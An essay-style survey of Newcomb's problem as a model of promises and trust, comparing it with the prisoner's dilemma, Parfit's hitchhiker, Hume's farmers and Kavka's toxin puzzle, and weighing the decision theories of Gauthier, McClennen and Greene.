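# Newcomb's problem as a model of commitment, reputation and trust

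## Newcomb's problem and the games it is compared with

Newcomb's problem is a puzzle about rational choice. Someone predicts what a person will do with a pair of boxes, fills the boxes according to the prediction, and then lets the person choose. William Newcomb, a theoretical physicist at the Lawrence Livermore laboratory, devised it, and the Harvard philosopher Robert Nozick first discussed it in print in 1969. Philosophers have argued about it since, mostly as a test of rival theories of rational decision.

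Some writers think the puzzle also describes ordinary life. People often reward one another in advance for acts they expect. Greene's dissertation on decision theory, *Rationality and Success* (2013), mentions parole, marriage, academic tenure and security clearances. A parole board releases a prisoner it expects to behave well, and any good behavior comes after the release. If such cases share the structure of Newcomb's problem, a view about the boxes also applies to promises and trust. Writers disagree about whether they do, usually because of a feature that short descriptions of the cases omit.

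### The two boxes

Nozick restated the problem in October 1973 in a letter to Martin Gardner, who wrote the mathematical games column of *Scientific American* and published the letter there in 1974. In the version Gardner prints in *Reflections on Newcomb's problem*, a being with an excellent record of predicting people's choices has set out two boxes. The first holds $1,000. The second holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take both boxes or only the second. If the being predicted that the agent would take only the second box, it put the million there. If it predicted that the agent would take both, or would let a random event decide, it left that box empty. The agent knows all of this. The being makes its prediction, then fills the boxes, and then the agent chooses. Taking only the second box is called one-boxing, and taking both is called two-boxing.

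Most later writers let the agent see the $1,000. Schmidtz and Wright (2008), in *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory*, note that both boxes were opaque in Nozick's original and that the change makes no difference to the structure. They trace the quarrel over the right choice to two ways of dividing up the possible states of the world. One can divide them by what is in the second box:

| | The million is there | The million is not there |
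|---|---|---|
| Take only the second box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

In either column, two-boxing yields $1,000 more than one-boxing. An act *dominates* another if it does better in every possible state, and this is the dominance argument for taking both boxes. Nothing the agent does now can change whether the money is already there.

One can also divide the states by whether the predictor got it right:

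| | The prediction is correct | The prediction is mistaken |
|---|---|---|
| Take only the second box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |

Neither act dominates in this table, so the agent needs to know how likely each column is. The expected-value argument for one-boxing is that the predictor is nearly always right, so the first column gets almost all the weight, and in that column one-boxing yields a million and two-boxing a thousand. Both tables contain the same four payoffs, and both describe the situation correctly.

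Of the first 148 of Gardner's readers who wrote in with a solution to Newcomb's problem, 89 favored one-boxing and 37 two-boxing. Another 13 thought the conditions were impossible or inconsistent, 4 thought no such predictor could exist, and 5 proposed to cheat. Many one-boxers believed the two-boxers were trying to outwit the predictor. Nozick replied that this misunderstands two-boxers, who fully expect to get $1,000 and still think it best to take both boxes.

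In 1969 Nozick tried allowing dominance reasoning only where the probabilities of the states do not depend on the act, but he gave up that rule because of cases like the following. A man knows that either S or T is his father. S carried a gene for a fatal disease that strikes in the mid-thirties, and people who inherit the gene also inherit a leaning toward scholarship. T did not have the gene. The son would somewhat prefer an academic career to professional baseball, but becoming an academic would be evidence that S was his father and that he will die young, so he chooses baseball. Nozick called this reasoning "perfectly wild", because the choice of career has no influence on who the father was. He cautioned, though, that a clear case does not decide a hard one merely by resembling it, and that anyone who draws the parallel must also explain why the hard case is less clear.

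### Two decision theories and a threshold

The two arguments have since developed into two general theories. Greene explains the difference through two kinds of supposing. If Shakespeare did not write *Hamlet*, somebody else did, since the play exists. But if Shakespeare had not written it, probably nobody would have. In the first case, one takes the supposition as information about the actual world and revises one's other beliefs to fit. In the second, one asks what would have happened if the supposition had been true.

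Evidential decision theory uses the first kind of supposing. An act is as good as the outcome one should expect on learning that one had done it:

V(A) = Σ P(S | A) × u(A, S)

Here A is an act, the sum runs over the possible states S, P(S | A) is the agent's probability for S given that A is done, and u(A, S) is the value of doing A in state S. Causal decision theory uses the second kind. An act is as good as what it would bring about:

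U(A) = Σ P(S) × u(A, S)

In this formula, the states S must be ones the act cannot influence, and their probabilities stay the same whichever act the agent considers. Anything the act does influence enters the formula through u. Causal decision theorists write the formula in several ways, but Greene reports that they generally agree the choice of version matters little.

Suppose the agent gives probability q to the million being in the second box. By the causal formula one-boxing is worth q × $1,000,000, and two-boxing is worth the same amount plus $1,000. The value of q drops out of the comparison, so the predictor's accuracy makes no difference. In the evidential formula the accuracy does all the work. Write B for the large prize, b for the small one, and p for the probability that the prediction is right, taking p to be the same for both acts. A one-boxer expects pB. A two-boxer is sure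 of the small prize and gets the large one only if the predictor has erred, so she expects (1 − p)B + b. One-boxing has the higher conditional expectation when

pB > (1 − p)B + b

which rearranges to

p > 1/2 + b/2B

With the usual prizes, the threshold for the predictor's accuracy is 0.5005. In *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, the statistician Neal (2026) calculates expected payoffs of $900,000 for one-boxing and $101,000 for two-boxing when the predictor is right 90% of the time.

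The two theories disagree even when the predictor is barely more accurate than a coin toss. The threshold rises as the prizes get closer in size, reaching 0.55 when the large prize is ten times the small one. It also rises if the second half-million is worth less to the agent than the first. Greene cites 0.68 for an agent who values money on a logarithmic scale, though his formula gives almost exactly two thirds.

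"Accuracy" here means the chance that the prediction is right *given the act*, and a high overall success rate does not guarantee it. If 95 people in 100 take both boxes, a predictor who forecasts two-boxing for everyone is right 95% of the time without distinguishing one-boxers from two-boxers. Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, therefore states the condition in terms of an average. The mean of the accuracy the agent expects if she one-boxes and the accuracy she expects if she two-boxes must exceed (1 + r)/2, where r is b/B. When the two accuracies are equal, this is the same threshold as before. The predictor who always forecasts two-boxing does not meet the condition, because she is right about every two-boxer and wrong about every one-boxer, which gives a mean of 0.5.

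Despite their differences, both theories rank the acts open to the agent by their expected results at the moment of choice, a policy that Greene calls straightforward maximization.

### The prisoner's dilemma

The game most often compared with Newcomb's problem is the prisoner's dilemma, which has no predictor. The police hold two partners in crime in separate cells, and a prosecutor offers each the same deal. If one confesses and the other keeps silent, the one who confessed goes free and the other serves a long sentence. If both confess, both serve a moderate sentence. If both keep silent, the prosecutor can convict them only of a minor charge. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the Rand Corporation studied a game with this structure in early 1950, and the mathematician Albert Tucker supplied the story about the prisoners.

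Game theorists call silence "cooperating" and confession "defecting", and replace the sentences with points. A common choice is 5 for the temptation of defecting alone (T), 3 for the reward of mutual cooperation (R), 1 for the punishment of mutual defection (P), and 0 for the "sucker" who cooperates alone (S). The row player's points come first:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
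| Cooperate | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Defect | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting earns 5 instead of 3 against a cooperator and 1 instead of 0 against a defector, so it dominates for both players. Two players who follow the dominance argument therefore get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating. Mutual defection is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, the only outcome where neither player could gain by changing only their own move. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), the dilemma in its simplest form requires only the ordering T > R > P > S, which here is 5 > 3 > 1 > 0. Some writers also require that R be at least the average of T and S. Here R is 3 and the average is 2.5, so two players who took turns exploiting each other would do worse than two who always cooperated.

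The prisoner's dilemma matrix resembles the first table of boxes, and Lewis counts the dilemma as two Newcomb problems side by side. But the payoffs alone don't show how likely the prisoners are to choose alike. That probability, the counterpart of p, has to come from outside the matrix.

### The hitchhiker and the farmers

In the prisoner's dilemma, neither player sees the other's move before choosing, whereas with a promise one side usually performs first and then has to wait for the other.

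In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) imagines that his car has broken down at midnight in a desert. The only other driver there, a stranger, comes by. Parfit has no money on him, so he offers a large reward, payable when they reach his home. But he is "transparent", meaning that he cannot lie convincingly, because a blush or his tone of voice always gives him away. He is also never self-denying, meaning that he never does what he believes will be worse for him. Paying would be worse for him once he is home, so he knows he would not pay. The stranger can tell and leaves him in the desert for the night, though a trustworthy person would have got the lift.

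Parfit argues that the man on the roadside could not simply decide to keep his word, because a person cannot decide to do something that he knows he will not do. If the man does decide to keep it, he must have stopped believing that he is never self-denying.

Greene spells out the assumptions that the story leaves unstated. The driver cares only about getting home and keeping his money, so neither gratitude nor the promise itself moves him. The stranger cannot punish him for refusing to pay, and the driver cannot bind himself in advance, for example by taking a drug that would make him pay. Changing any of these assumptions would change the decision he faces. Greene then supposes that the lift is worth $1,000,000 to the driver, the reward is $1,000, and the stranger picks up 90% of those who would pay and 10% of those who would not. A driver who would pay can therefore expect 0.9 × $999,000,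 or $899,100, and one who would not can expect $100,000.

These figures differ slightly from those for the boxes. A one-boxer gives up the $1,000 whether or not the million is there, while a driver who would pay loses it only if he gets the lift. Drivers who would pay therefore start to do better once accuracy exceeds B/(2B − b), or about 0.50025. The numerical difference is tiny, but it reflects a different order of events, because a driver whom the stranger leaves behind never has the chance to pay or refuse.

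David Hume told a similar story in 1740, in *Of the Obligation of Promises*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature*. One farmer's corn is ripe today, and his neighbor's will be ripe tomorrow. Both would profit if they worked together on each field in turn, but neither feels any kindness toward the other. The neighbor expects no help in return for his work today, so he stays at home: "Here then I leave you to labour alone." The next day the farmer does the same, and both lose their harvests "for want of mutual confidence and security."

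Hume's farmers play a prisoner's dilemma in which one farmer moves first, and with the payoffs above we can solve it by working backwards from the second farmer's choice. If the first farmer has helped, the second gets 5 by staying at home and 3 by returning the favor. If the first has not helped, the second gets 1 by staying at home and 0 by helping. The second farmer therefore stays at home in either case. The first farmer can work this out, and since helping would leave him with 0 and not helping with 1, he does not help. Unlike the prisoners, the second farmer knows the other's move before choosing, but he still ends up with 1 instead of the 3 he would get if both helped.

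The farmer whose corn is ripe today corresponds to the agent in Newcomb's problem, and his neighbor corresponds to the predictor. The neighbor's help is the large prize, and the day's work owed in return is the small one. Unlike the predictor in Parfit's case, Hume's neighbor has no special insight into this particular farmer. He predicts ingratitude from what he knows of men in general and of the coolness between the two of them, so even a farmer who would have returned the favor loses his harvest. Reliability brings help only when the neighbor can recognize it, which is why the philosopher David Gauthier discusses such cases on the assumption that the parties are transparent. Hume's own remedy was the promise, since a man who breaks one risks "never being trusted again". This remedy depends on future dealings between the parties, and there are none in Nozick's problem or in a single harvest.

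### Closed and open problems

In both stories, unlike in Nozick's, the agent knows the prediction when his turn comes. The driver is already home, so he knows that the stranger predicted he would pay, and the farmer's corn is in the barn, so he knows that his neighbor expected a return. Greene calls a Newcomb problem *closed* when the agent must choose without knowing the prediction and *open* when the agent already knows it. The philosophers Allan Gibbard and William Harper described an open version of Nozick's problem, in which the agent opens the second box and takes whatever is inside before deciding whether to take the $1,000.

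The change reverses evidential decision theory's recommendation. In the closed problem, it recommends leaving the $1,000, because doing so is good evidence that the million is in the second box, while causal decision theory recommends taking the $1,000. Once the agent has seen whether the million is there, her choice gives her no further evidence about it, so both theories recommend taking the extra $1,000. Both also recommend refusing to pay the stranger once the agent is home.

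The threshold of 0.5005 also means something different in closed and open problems. In a closed problem, above it, one-boxing has the higher expectation for the agent at the moment of choice. In an open problem, the agent has no such comparison left to make at that moment, and the threshold applies instead to *kinds* of agent. Above it, people who would leave the $1,000 end up richer on average than people who would take it, because of what the predictor did before they chose.

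Neal points out that in the open version, an agent's plan can determine whether the prediction about her comes true. If she resolves to take both boxes when she sees the million and only one when she sees an empty box, she will do the opposite of whatever was predicted. If she resolves to leave the $1,000 when the million is there and take it otherwise, she will do whatever was predicted. In the closed problem the agent never sees the prediction, so it cannot affect what she does. Anyone who describes a predictor in an open problem as "90% accurate" therefore has to specify which prediction counts as right for people whose choice depends on what they see.

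Greene thinks that closed problems may be very rare and that open ones are common, since people often treat one another according to forecasts and do not hide the results. If so, philosophers have argued most about the closed version, which least resembles a promise.

### What a prediction rests on

None of these cases works without a forecast that beats chance, and the forecaster needs some ground for it.

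One ground for prediction is *examination* of the agent as she is now. Nozick's being may be a graduate student from another planet who measures people's brains before predicting. Parfit's stranger watches the driver for a blush. Philosophers disagree about what such an examiner must be able to detect. For Parfit it is the driver's belief about what he will do, and for Gauthier it is a disposition, or standing tendency to act in a certain way. In John Broome's story about a shepherd who would like to buy off a wolf with a lamb, to be handed over once the flock is safe, it is the shepherd's intention. Greene argues that all of these are merely tools for predicting what the agent will do. A stranger who thought that the driver sincerely meant to pay but would change his mind at the front door would drive on.

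An agent who knows that the predictor is going to examine them has a reason to be disposed to take one box when it does. Several of Gardner's correspondents saw this. They would try hard to become one-boxers if the predictor had not yet made its prediction, but would take both boxes if it had. Some hoped to become one-boxers before the prediction and then switch at the last minute. Nozick remarked that this underestimates the predictor.

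A second ground is the agent's *record*, or the records of people like her. Nozick's being has often predicted this agent correctly before, and Neal lets his predictor consult facts such as a participant's age and course grades. Neal argues that an ordinary statistician could beat the threshold without exotic technology by sorting people into categories and looking up what each category has usually done. But the agent must not know too much about the method. Neal borrows a case from another paper in which the predictor asks a contestant only whether she is a graduate student in philosophy. She is, and she knows that philosophy students nearly always take both boxes. She can therefore infer that the second box is empty before she decides, which makes a closed problem very like an open one. The problem stays closed only if, given her choice, nothing she knows about herself changes her estimate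 of the predictor's accuracy.

The third ground is *likeness*. Lewis suggests finding out what someone will do by making a replica of her, putting it in a replica of her situation, and watching what it does. The replica might be an atom-by-atom copy or a pattern of beads on an abacus, and it need not be a good one, because the threshold is so low. The easiest replica of a person to find is another person facing the same choice. On Lewis's account, the forecast can come before, during or after the choice, provided the choice has no effect on it.

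Neal doubts that this proviso always holds. He argues that only a full simulation of a person's thoughts could give nearly perfect predictions, and that on some views of consciousness the simulated person would have the same experiences as the real one. An agent in front of the boxes could not then tell whether she was the real person or the simulation. If she is the simulation, her choice helps determine what goes into the box, and Neal concludes that in this special case causal decision theory also favors taking only one box.

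Computer programs do not have to rely on likeness to predict each other, because one program can take another's code as input and run it before making a move. The philosopher Peter Danielson studied prisoner's dilemmas between programs of this sort. Reading the other program's code does not guarantee a prediction, however. If a program written to copy its opponent's move plays one written to do the opposite, each may keep running the other forever without either making a move.

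## The view that keeping faith is rational when others can predict you

If the stranded driver in Parfit's story follows causal or evidential decision theory, he will probably spend the night in the desert. Some philosophers count this against both theories. In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), David Gauthier argued that a rational person would keep such bargains with people who can tell in advance whether he will. McClennen (1988), in *Constrained Maximization and Resolute Choice*, Greene, and the inventors of functional decision theory also think the driver should pay, though they disagree about why.

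### One problem under several names

For Greene, the driver's beliefs, the farmer's disposition and the shepherd's intentions matter only as evidence of what each of them will do. If the stranger can see that the driver believes he will not pay, but expects him to change his mind when he gets home, the stranger will pick him up. In Parfit's version, that same belief left the driver stranded.

Greene therefore takes transparency to mean being reliably predictable. If a lift is worth $1,000,000, the reward is $1,000, and the chance of rescue is 90% for drivers who would pay and 10% for those who wouldn't, the first group can expect $899,100 and the second $100,000. The same calculation applies to the farmer who owes a day's work and the shepherd who owes a lamb, if the values are the same. It also applies to a version of Newcomb's problem that Greene takes from the philosopher James Joyce.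 On Monday, a rich psychologist offers a woman $1,000 and tells her that he put $1,000,000 in her bank account the previous Friday if he expected her to refuse. If she checks her balance on her phone before answering, she is in the same position as the driver at his front door. Greene concludes that all these stories are the same open Newcomb problem.

The problem also arises for unselfish people. The psychologist could offer to give the money to an effective charity. An act utilitarian, who always does whatever produces the most good for everyone, would accept the $1,000 for the charity, and so would probably have cost it the million.

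Greene also claims that, leaving aside puzzles with infinitely many decisions or infinite payoffs, only cases of this kind cause problems for straightforward maximizers. A straightforward maximizer picks the act with the best expected consequences at the moment of choice. Another policy can do better only if some benefit depends on what the agent will choose later, or would choose in another situation, and that dependence comes from a reliable prediction.

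### How accurate the prediction has to be

The large gap between $899,100 and $100,000 owes a lot to the prices. Let *a* be the chance of a lift for drivers who would pay and *c* the chance for those who would not, with B the value of the lift and b the reward. Payers do better on average when a(B − b) > cB, or

a/c > B/(B − b)

At the prices above, being a payer is an advantage even if strangers pick up payers only about 0.1% more often than non-payers. If the reward is half of what the lift is worth, they must pick up payers more than twice as often. When strangers stop for 99% of payers and 90% of non-payers, being a payer is an advantage only if the reward is less than about 9% of the value of the lift.

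If the stranger is equally accurate about both kinds of driver, the condition reduces to the earlier threshold of B/(2B − b). Both that threshold and the one for the closed boxes climb toward certainty as the cost of keeping faith nears the benefit:

| Cost of keeping faith, as a share of the benefit | Accuracy needed for the hitchhiker | Accuracy needed for the closed boxes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 50.025% | 50.05% |
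| 10% | 52.6% | 55% |
| 50% | 66.7% | 75% |
| 90% | 90.9% | 95% |
| 99% | 99.0% | 99.5% |

With the points used earlier, Hume's farmers belong in the third row. The neighbor's help raises the farmer's score from 1 to 5, and returning the favor lowers it by 2. Being someone who returns favors therefore improves the farmer's expected score only if the neighbor's predictions about farmers are right more than two thirds of the time. So the claim that a predictor need only be slightly better than chance holds for the desert case and Newcomb's million-dollar box, but not for an exchange of roughly equal favors.

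### Kavka's toxin puzzle

Philosophers often discuss the hitchhiker alongside a puzzle Gregory Kavka published in 1983. An eccentric billionaire offers someone a million dollars for intending, at midnight tonight, to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make her painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. If she has the intention at midnight, the money will be in her account by morning, hours before she is due to drink. She is then free to change her mind.

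Greene denies that this is another case in which a straightforward maximizer loses a fortune for lack of resolve, because the billionaire pays for an intention and does not care whether she drinks. Straightforward maximization recommends acquiring the intention before midnight, if possible, and dropping it afterward. An agent who follows both pieces of advice gets the million and stays well. If the billionaire instead paid those he *predicted* would drink, the advice not to drink would make a favorable prediction unlikely, and straightforward maximizers would lose the money because of how they choose.

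Paying for predicted drinking differs from paying for an intention to drink when the agent can bind herself. Suppose that before midnight she arranges for a machine to pour the toxin down her throat the next afternoon. A billionaire who pays for predicted drinking will now pay her. In the original puzzle, the arrangement does not guarantee payment, because it ensures that she will drink but not that she *intends* to. Kavka overlooked this, and Greene credits McClennen with the correction.

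Greene's verdict depends on the agent being able to get the intention. Parfit's driver could not simply decide to keep his word, because he knew he would not keep it, and the agent facing the toxin seems to have the same problem. If she knows she will drop the intention at one minute past midnight, it is hard to see how she can have it at midnight. A pill that produced the intention would solve her problem, but without one, a person who sticks to her plans might well collect more than a straightforward maximizer. Greene leaves open whether anyone can rationally intend what she expects to have no reason to do, which he considers a question for the theory of intention.

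### How common the cases are

Greene points out that people reward one another for predicted behavior all the time, but never for bare intentions. In one of his examples, a man predicts his own behavior. He would like to go running but can't face his usual four laps, so he makes a deal with himself to run only three. The deal gets him out of the house only if he expects to stop after three. If he suspects that he will feel like going on by then, he is facing four laps again and stays at home. Running three laps instead of none corresponds to the large prize in Newcomb's problem, and the fourth lap corresponds to the small prize he must forgo.

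Nate Soares, who later co-invented functional decision theory, goes further in a blog post titled *Newcomblike problems are the norm*. He argues that most decisions involving other people are "Newcomblike" because people constantly give away how they decide. Posture, tone of voice and small facial expressions are hard to control, and others act on what they pick up from them. These signals need not be very accurate, as long as they vary with what the person is going to do.

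Soares's example is a job interview. A candidate who comes across as confident will get the job, worth $100,000, whether she then acts boldly or timidly. If she comes across as shy, acting timidly gets her nothing, and acting boldly gets her laughed at, which counts as a loss of $10. She can't tell what the interviewer thinks of her, but timidity does as well as boldness if she seems confident and better if she seems shy. However, a candidate who knows she is going to be timid looks shy when she walks in, and so doesn't get the job. Because boldness costs at most $10, bold candidates do better on average even if candidates' manner matches their later behavior only very slightly more often than chance.

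Soares's category is much wider than Greene's. When he worked at Google, he pitched projects differently to each team lead, depending on what he thought would appeal to them, and he counts this as putting them in Newcomblike situations. Perhaps it did, in that he acted on a prediction. But he gives no reason to think that a team lead would have done better by being someone who turned down projects she liked. Soares also says that in many such situations other people's knowledge doesn't affect the payoffs enough to matter, and that people mostly cope because they value honor and fairness for their own sake, which changes the payoffs. On any of the theories, a driver who would be miserable after cheating the stranger does best by paying him. Soares makes a good case that prediction is everywhere in social life. It is harder to show how often prediction leaves someone better off for being disposed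 to turn down what is best at the moment of choice, and he gives examples of this but doesn't estimate how common it is.

Andrew Critch, a mathematician who works on AI, applies Newcomb's problem to trust in *Deserving Trust / Grokking Newcomb's Problem*. One person judges another's character, gives her a valuable opportunity and hopes she won't exploit it. Critch calls this a probabilistic version of Newcomb's problem with glass boxes. Because the person who trusts may be a poor judge, he imagines a predictor who is perfect 10% of the time and otherwise guesses at random. Even then, people who would leave the $1,000 are ten percentage points more likely to find the million. Being such a person is worth $100,000 on average and costs at most $1,000.

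Greene asks what would have been the best plan, whereas Critch says that a person about to exploit someone's trust is making a mistake of *fact*. If the predictor works by imagining her in front of the full box, then her way of deciding has already run once in the predictor's head, and she cannot tell that occasion from the real one. She might reply that she is conscious and an imagined person is not. But if her rule is to take the extra money whenever she is conscious, a successful predictor must have imagined her following that same rule, so consciousness cannot serve as the rule's test of whether it is running in her own head or in the predictor's. A woman about to let down a friend who trusted her should therefore allow for the possibility that he is still deciding whether to trust her.

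The argument is ingenious, but it covers only some of the ways people predict one another. A friend who imagines how someone would act may be running something like that person's own reasoning, but a landlord who checks the person's record of paying rent isn't, and neither is a stranger who has noticed that people who blush tend not to pay. For predictors like these, Critch would have to rely on the claim that trustworthy people do better on average, which his opponents already accept.

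He also says that the strength of this reason for loyalty depends on how well the other person understood her when offering the opportunity. Greene's theory has a similar consequence. It gives no reason to pay to a driver who learns that the stranger picks up everyone. Most people would say that a promise to an undiscerning lender binds as much as a promise to a shrewd one. Critch does not deny this, because he thinks there are other reasons for honesty, including care for the person who trusted you. But the argument from prediction, taken alone, gives less protection to people who are easily fooled.

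### Gauthier's condition

Gauthier's theory concerns cases in which *both* sides must decide whether to cooperate. A constrained maximizer cooperates with people she expects to cooperate in return, if the arrangement is fair enough. Otherwise she behaves like a straightforward maximizer. McClennen illustrates the difference with a prisoner's dilemma repeated a known number of times. Both types may begin by cooperating and then copy the other player's last move. In the final round, a straightforward maximizer defects, but a constrained maximizer still cooperates if she expects the other player to be a constrained maximizer too.

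If everyone can see everyone else's type, being a constrained maximizer has no disadvantage, because she cooperates with others like her and refuses to cooperate with the rest. A straightforward maximizer would most like to defect while the other player cooperates, but nobody who can see his type will cooperate with him. As McClennen puts it, the constrained maximizer gains from the opportunities that others give her, not from the choices she makes once she has them.

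Gauthier thought that this assumption was too strong and supposed instead that people are *translucent*, so that others can read them imperfectly. He set the worst outcome, cooperating alone, at 0 and the best, defecting alone, at 1. Suppose that mutual non-cooperation is worth 1/3 and mutual cooperation 2/3. Three probabilities then matter:

- p is the chance that two constrained maximizers who meet recognize each other and cooperate.
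- q is the chance that a constrained maximizer who meets a straightforward one fails to recognize him and gets exploited.
- r is the share of constrained maximizers in the population.

Everyone can count on 1/3 unless something better or worse happens. A constrained maximizer meets another and cooperates successfully with probability rp, which gains her 1/3. She meets a straightforward maximizer and falls victim to him with probability (1 − r)q, which loses her 1/3. A straightforward maximizer exploits someone with probability rq, which gains him 2/3. Their expected results are therefore:

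constrained: 1/3 + rp/3 − (1 − r)q/3

straightforward: 1/3 + 2rq/3

The constrained maximizer expects more when rp − (1 − r)q > 2rq. Collecting the terms in q gives rp > (1 + r)q, and dividing by rq gives

p/q > 1 + 1/r

*Morals by Agreement* writes the right-hand side in the equivalent form (r + 1)/r. If half the population are constrained maximizers, successful cooperation between two of them must be more than three times as likely as exploitation when one of them meets a straightforward maximizer. That ratio must exceed 5 if a quarter are constrained maximizers, and 101 if only one person in a hundred is. In Gauthier's example, the population is evenly divided, and constrained maximizers cooperate in two thirds of their meetings with each other and avoid exploitation in four fifths of their meetings with the rest. The ratio is then 10/3, just above the required 3. The constrained maximizer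 expects 37/90 and the straightforward maximizer 36/90.

The condition also depends on the payoffs. Write n for the value of non-cooperation and m for the value of mutual cooperation, and it becomes

p/q > (1 − n)/(m − n) + (1 − r)n/(r(m − n))

If the usual prisoner's dilemma points are rescaled to run from 0 to 1, n is 1/5 and m is 3/5, and the ratio must exceed 2.5 in an evenly divided population. If n stays at 1/3 but m is only 0.4, the ratio must exceed 15. As with the hitchhiker, people need to be much better judges of character when they gain little from cooperating.

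Suppose that everyone reads the other person's type correctly with probability *a*, and that errors are independent. Constrained maximizers will then sometimes misread each other, and one will cooperate while the other defects. Franssen (1994), in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, amends Gauthier's model to allow for this accidental exploitation. With payoffs of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, counting these accidents gives the condition *a*/(1 − *a*) > 1 + 1/*r*, where *r* is the proportion of constrained maximizers. Readings must be right more than 75% of the time when half the population are constrained maximizers, and more than about 92% of the time when a tenth are. Even when everyone else is a constrained maximizer, they must be right more than two thirds of the time, well above the 50.05% needed for the boxes. Gauthier's case therefore depends on how well people actually read one another.

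### When both sides choose what to be

Franssen's more basic objection is that Gauthier's calculation takes r as given, as if one person were deciding what to be before joining a population whose habits are already fixed. This treats the others as simply following a rule rather than choosing rationally. But Gauthier's theory is about rational people, each of whom is supposed to be making the same decision. Franssen argues that when two rational choosers confront each other, both will become constrained maximizers only under "very demanding assumptions".

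Gauthier's own figures show the difficulty. Let two people each choose a disposition before they meet, knowing that p is 2/3 and q is 1/5. The entries are the expected results for the person choosing the row:

| | Other is constrained | Other is straightforward |
|---|---|---|
| Be constrained | 0.56 | 0.27 |
| Be straightforward | 0.47 | 0.33 |

Being constrained is the better choice if the other person is constrained too, and the worse one if the other is straightforward, so either pair of matching choices is a Nash equilibrium. A person should choose to be constrained only if she thinks there is at least a 3/7 chance, about 43%, that the other will. Knowing that they are both rational doesn't justify that estimate, because rational people could end up in either equilibrium.

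Game theorists call this an assurance game: each side is willing to do its part if it can count on the other. Gauthier later reached a related view by another route. *David Gauthier's Contractarian Moral Theory* (Uzan-Milofsky, 2006) reports that he gave up defending several parts of the book in 1993, and came to think that the prisoner's dilemma had been the wrong starting point. He thought a theory of rational cooperation had to solve an assurance game, which involves plans and trust over time.

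Better information about the other player does not by itself guarantee the good equilibrium. The game theory paper *Observable Strategies, Commitments, and Contracts* considers players who can roughly observe each other's kind of strategy and base their own choices on it. It proves that, for any finite two-player game, some arrangement of this sort has equilibria close to any possible outcome that gives each player at least what he could secure alone. These outcomes include cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, but also lopsided bargains in which one side takes nearly all of the gains.

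Franssen's objection is much weaker against the hitchhiker case. The stranger does not have to be a constrained maximizer, because he profits from picking up a driver who will pay. Only the driver has to give something up after getting what he wanted. If strangers already look for signs of honesty, a rational driver has a reason to become honest before he breaks down, whatever other drivers have chosen. But this reason would weaken if nearly every driver were honest, because strangers would then have little cause to look for the signs, and a driver who lacked them would get a lift anyway.

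Whether Gauthier's theory extends to exchanges where one side goes first is disputed, though Gauthier discussed Hume's farmers as if it did. Eroğlu (2026), in *On the Possibility of Ex-Ante Constrained Maximization*, reads *Morals by Agreement* as covering only simultaneous exchanges, and proposes an extension for people who provide a public benefit before anyone has agreed to pay for it. On this proposal, acting first can be rational for the provider, and those who benefit are then obliged to become constrained maximizers themselves. This obligation arises only after they have benefited, which is when the driver has most reason to ask why he should pay.

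### Reasons to pay after the rescue

Even if it is useful to be the kind of person who pays, the driver can still ask, once he is safely home, why he should hand over the $1,000. Gauthier replied that if it is rational to have a disposition, it is rational to act on it, which Parfit denied. Greene restates Gauthier's principle in terms of plans, so that an agent should now do what a plan requires if following it would have maximized expected utility at some earlier time. But a plan to pay is the best one before the stranger makes up his mind and the worse one afterwards, so the principle doesn't determine whether the driver should pay unless it specifies *which* earlier time counts.

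For McClennen, the time that matters is when the agent actually made a resolution. A resolute chooser works out the best plan, resolves to follow it and later acts on the resolution because she made it. The driver can see before he speaks to the stranger that a plan to pay will serve him best, so he resolves to pay and does so when he gets home.

On McClennen's account, the person who pays is acting on his own preferences. If he compared the two outcomes without regard to how he had reached them, he would rather have the $1,000 than not, but as someone partway through carrying out a plan, he prefers to pay. McClennen therefore finds the name "constrained maximizer" a little misleading, since such a person does what he most prefers among the acts open to him. McClennen also insists that the standard is one of individual rationality. People who cooperate with others they know to be rational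 are furthering their own interests, rather than acting for the good of the group.

Most decision theorists would object to preferences that vary with the agent's plans, because they resemble the inconsistencies psychologists find when people respond differently to two descriptions of the same choice. McClennen replies that such preferences are sometimes useful "and hence rational", but Parfit rejected the inference from usefulness to rationality.

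Greene sees a different weakness: a resolute chooser can act only on resolutions she has had the chance to make. In the standard version of Newcomb's problem, the agent learns of the prediction only once she is in front of the boxes. She has made no resolution, so she takes both boxes and does as badly as anyone. This weakness matters less for promises, because people usually know what they are undertaking. But a parole board or a bank may assess someone without their knowledge, and McClennen's theory gives that person no reason to act differently from a straightforward maximizer. In his 1990 book, McClennen left open the possibility of appealing to what an agent would have resolved had she considered the matter, but he didn't develop it.

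Christopher Meacham developed one such theory in 2010, without endorsing it. An agent follows whichever overall strategy she would have chosen from her initial beliefs, before she had any evidence. Greene thinks that this disregards too much evidence. If those initial beliefs leave the driver with no idea of where he is in time, he has to consider both the possibility that the stranger has not yet decided and the possibility that he has. With a near-perfect predictor, a lift worth $1,000,000 and a reward of $1,000, he should plan to pay only if the probability that the stranger has not yet decided is above 0.001. If that probability is 0.5, he should refuse to pay any reward above $500,000. The advice then depends on where the prediction falls in the span of days that the driver might be living through, which seems irrelevant to whether he should pay.

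Under Greene's own theory, *inceptive maximization*, the agent evaluates plans as if she were at an earlier time, with the rest of her knowledge unchanged. She should follow the plan that would have maximized expected utility at the beginning. Greene first considers taking this to be the beginning of her life, but he prefers the beginning of everything, because otherwise it would make a great difference whether someone predicted her behavior just before her birth or just after it. She doesn't need to have made the plan in advance, and need only ask, when the choice arrives, which plan would have been best from that starting point.

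Greene adds a second psychologist to Joyce's story to show that it isn't enough for a plan to have been best at *some* earlier time. Before Joyce's psychologist makes his prediction, a colleague deposits $1,000,000,000 if she expects the woman to *accept* the $1,000. Both psychologists are right 90% of the time. Between the two predictions, the best plan is to refuse, since accepting would probably cost the woman the million. Before either prediction, the best plan is to accept, with an expected value of about $900 million against about $101 million for refusing. A rule that endorses any plan that was best at some earlier time therefore recommends both acts. Comparing the plans from the very beginning takes both predictions into account, and it favors accepting because of the possible billion.

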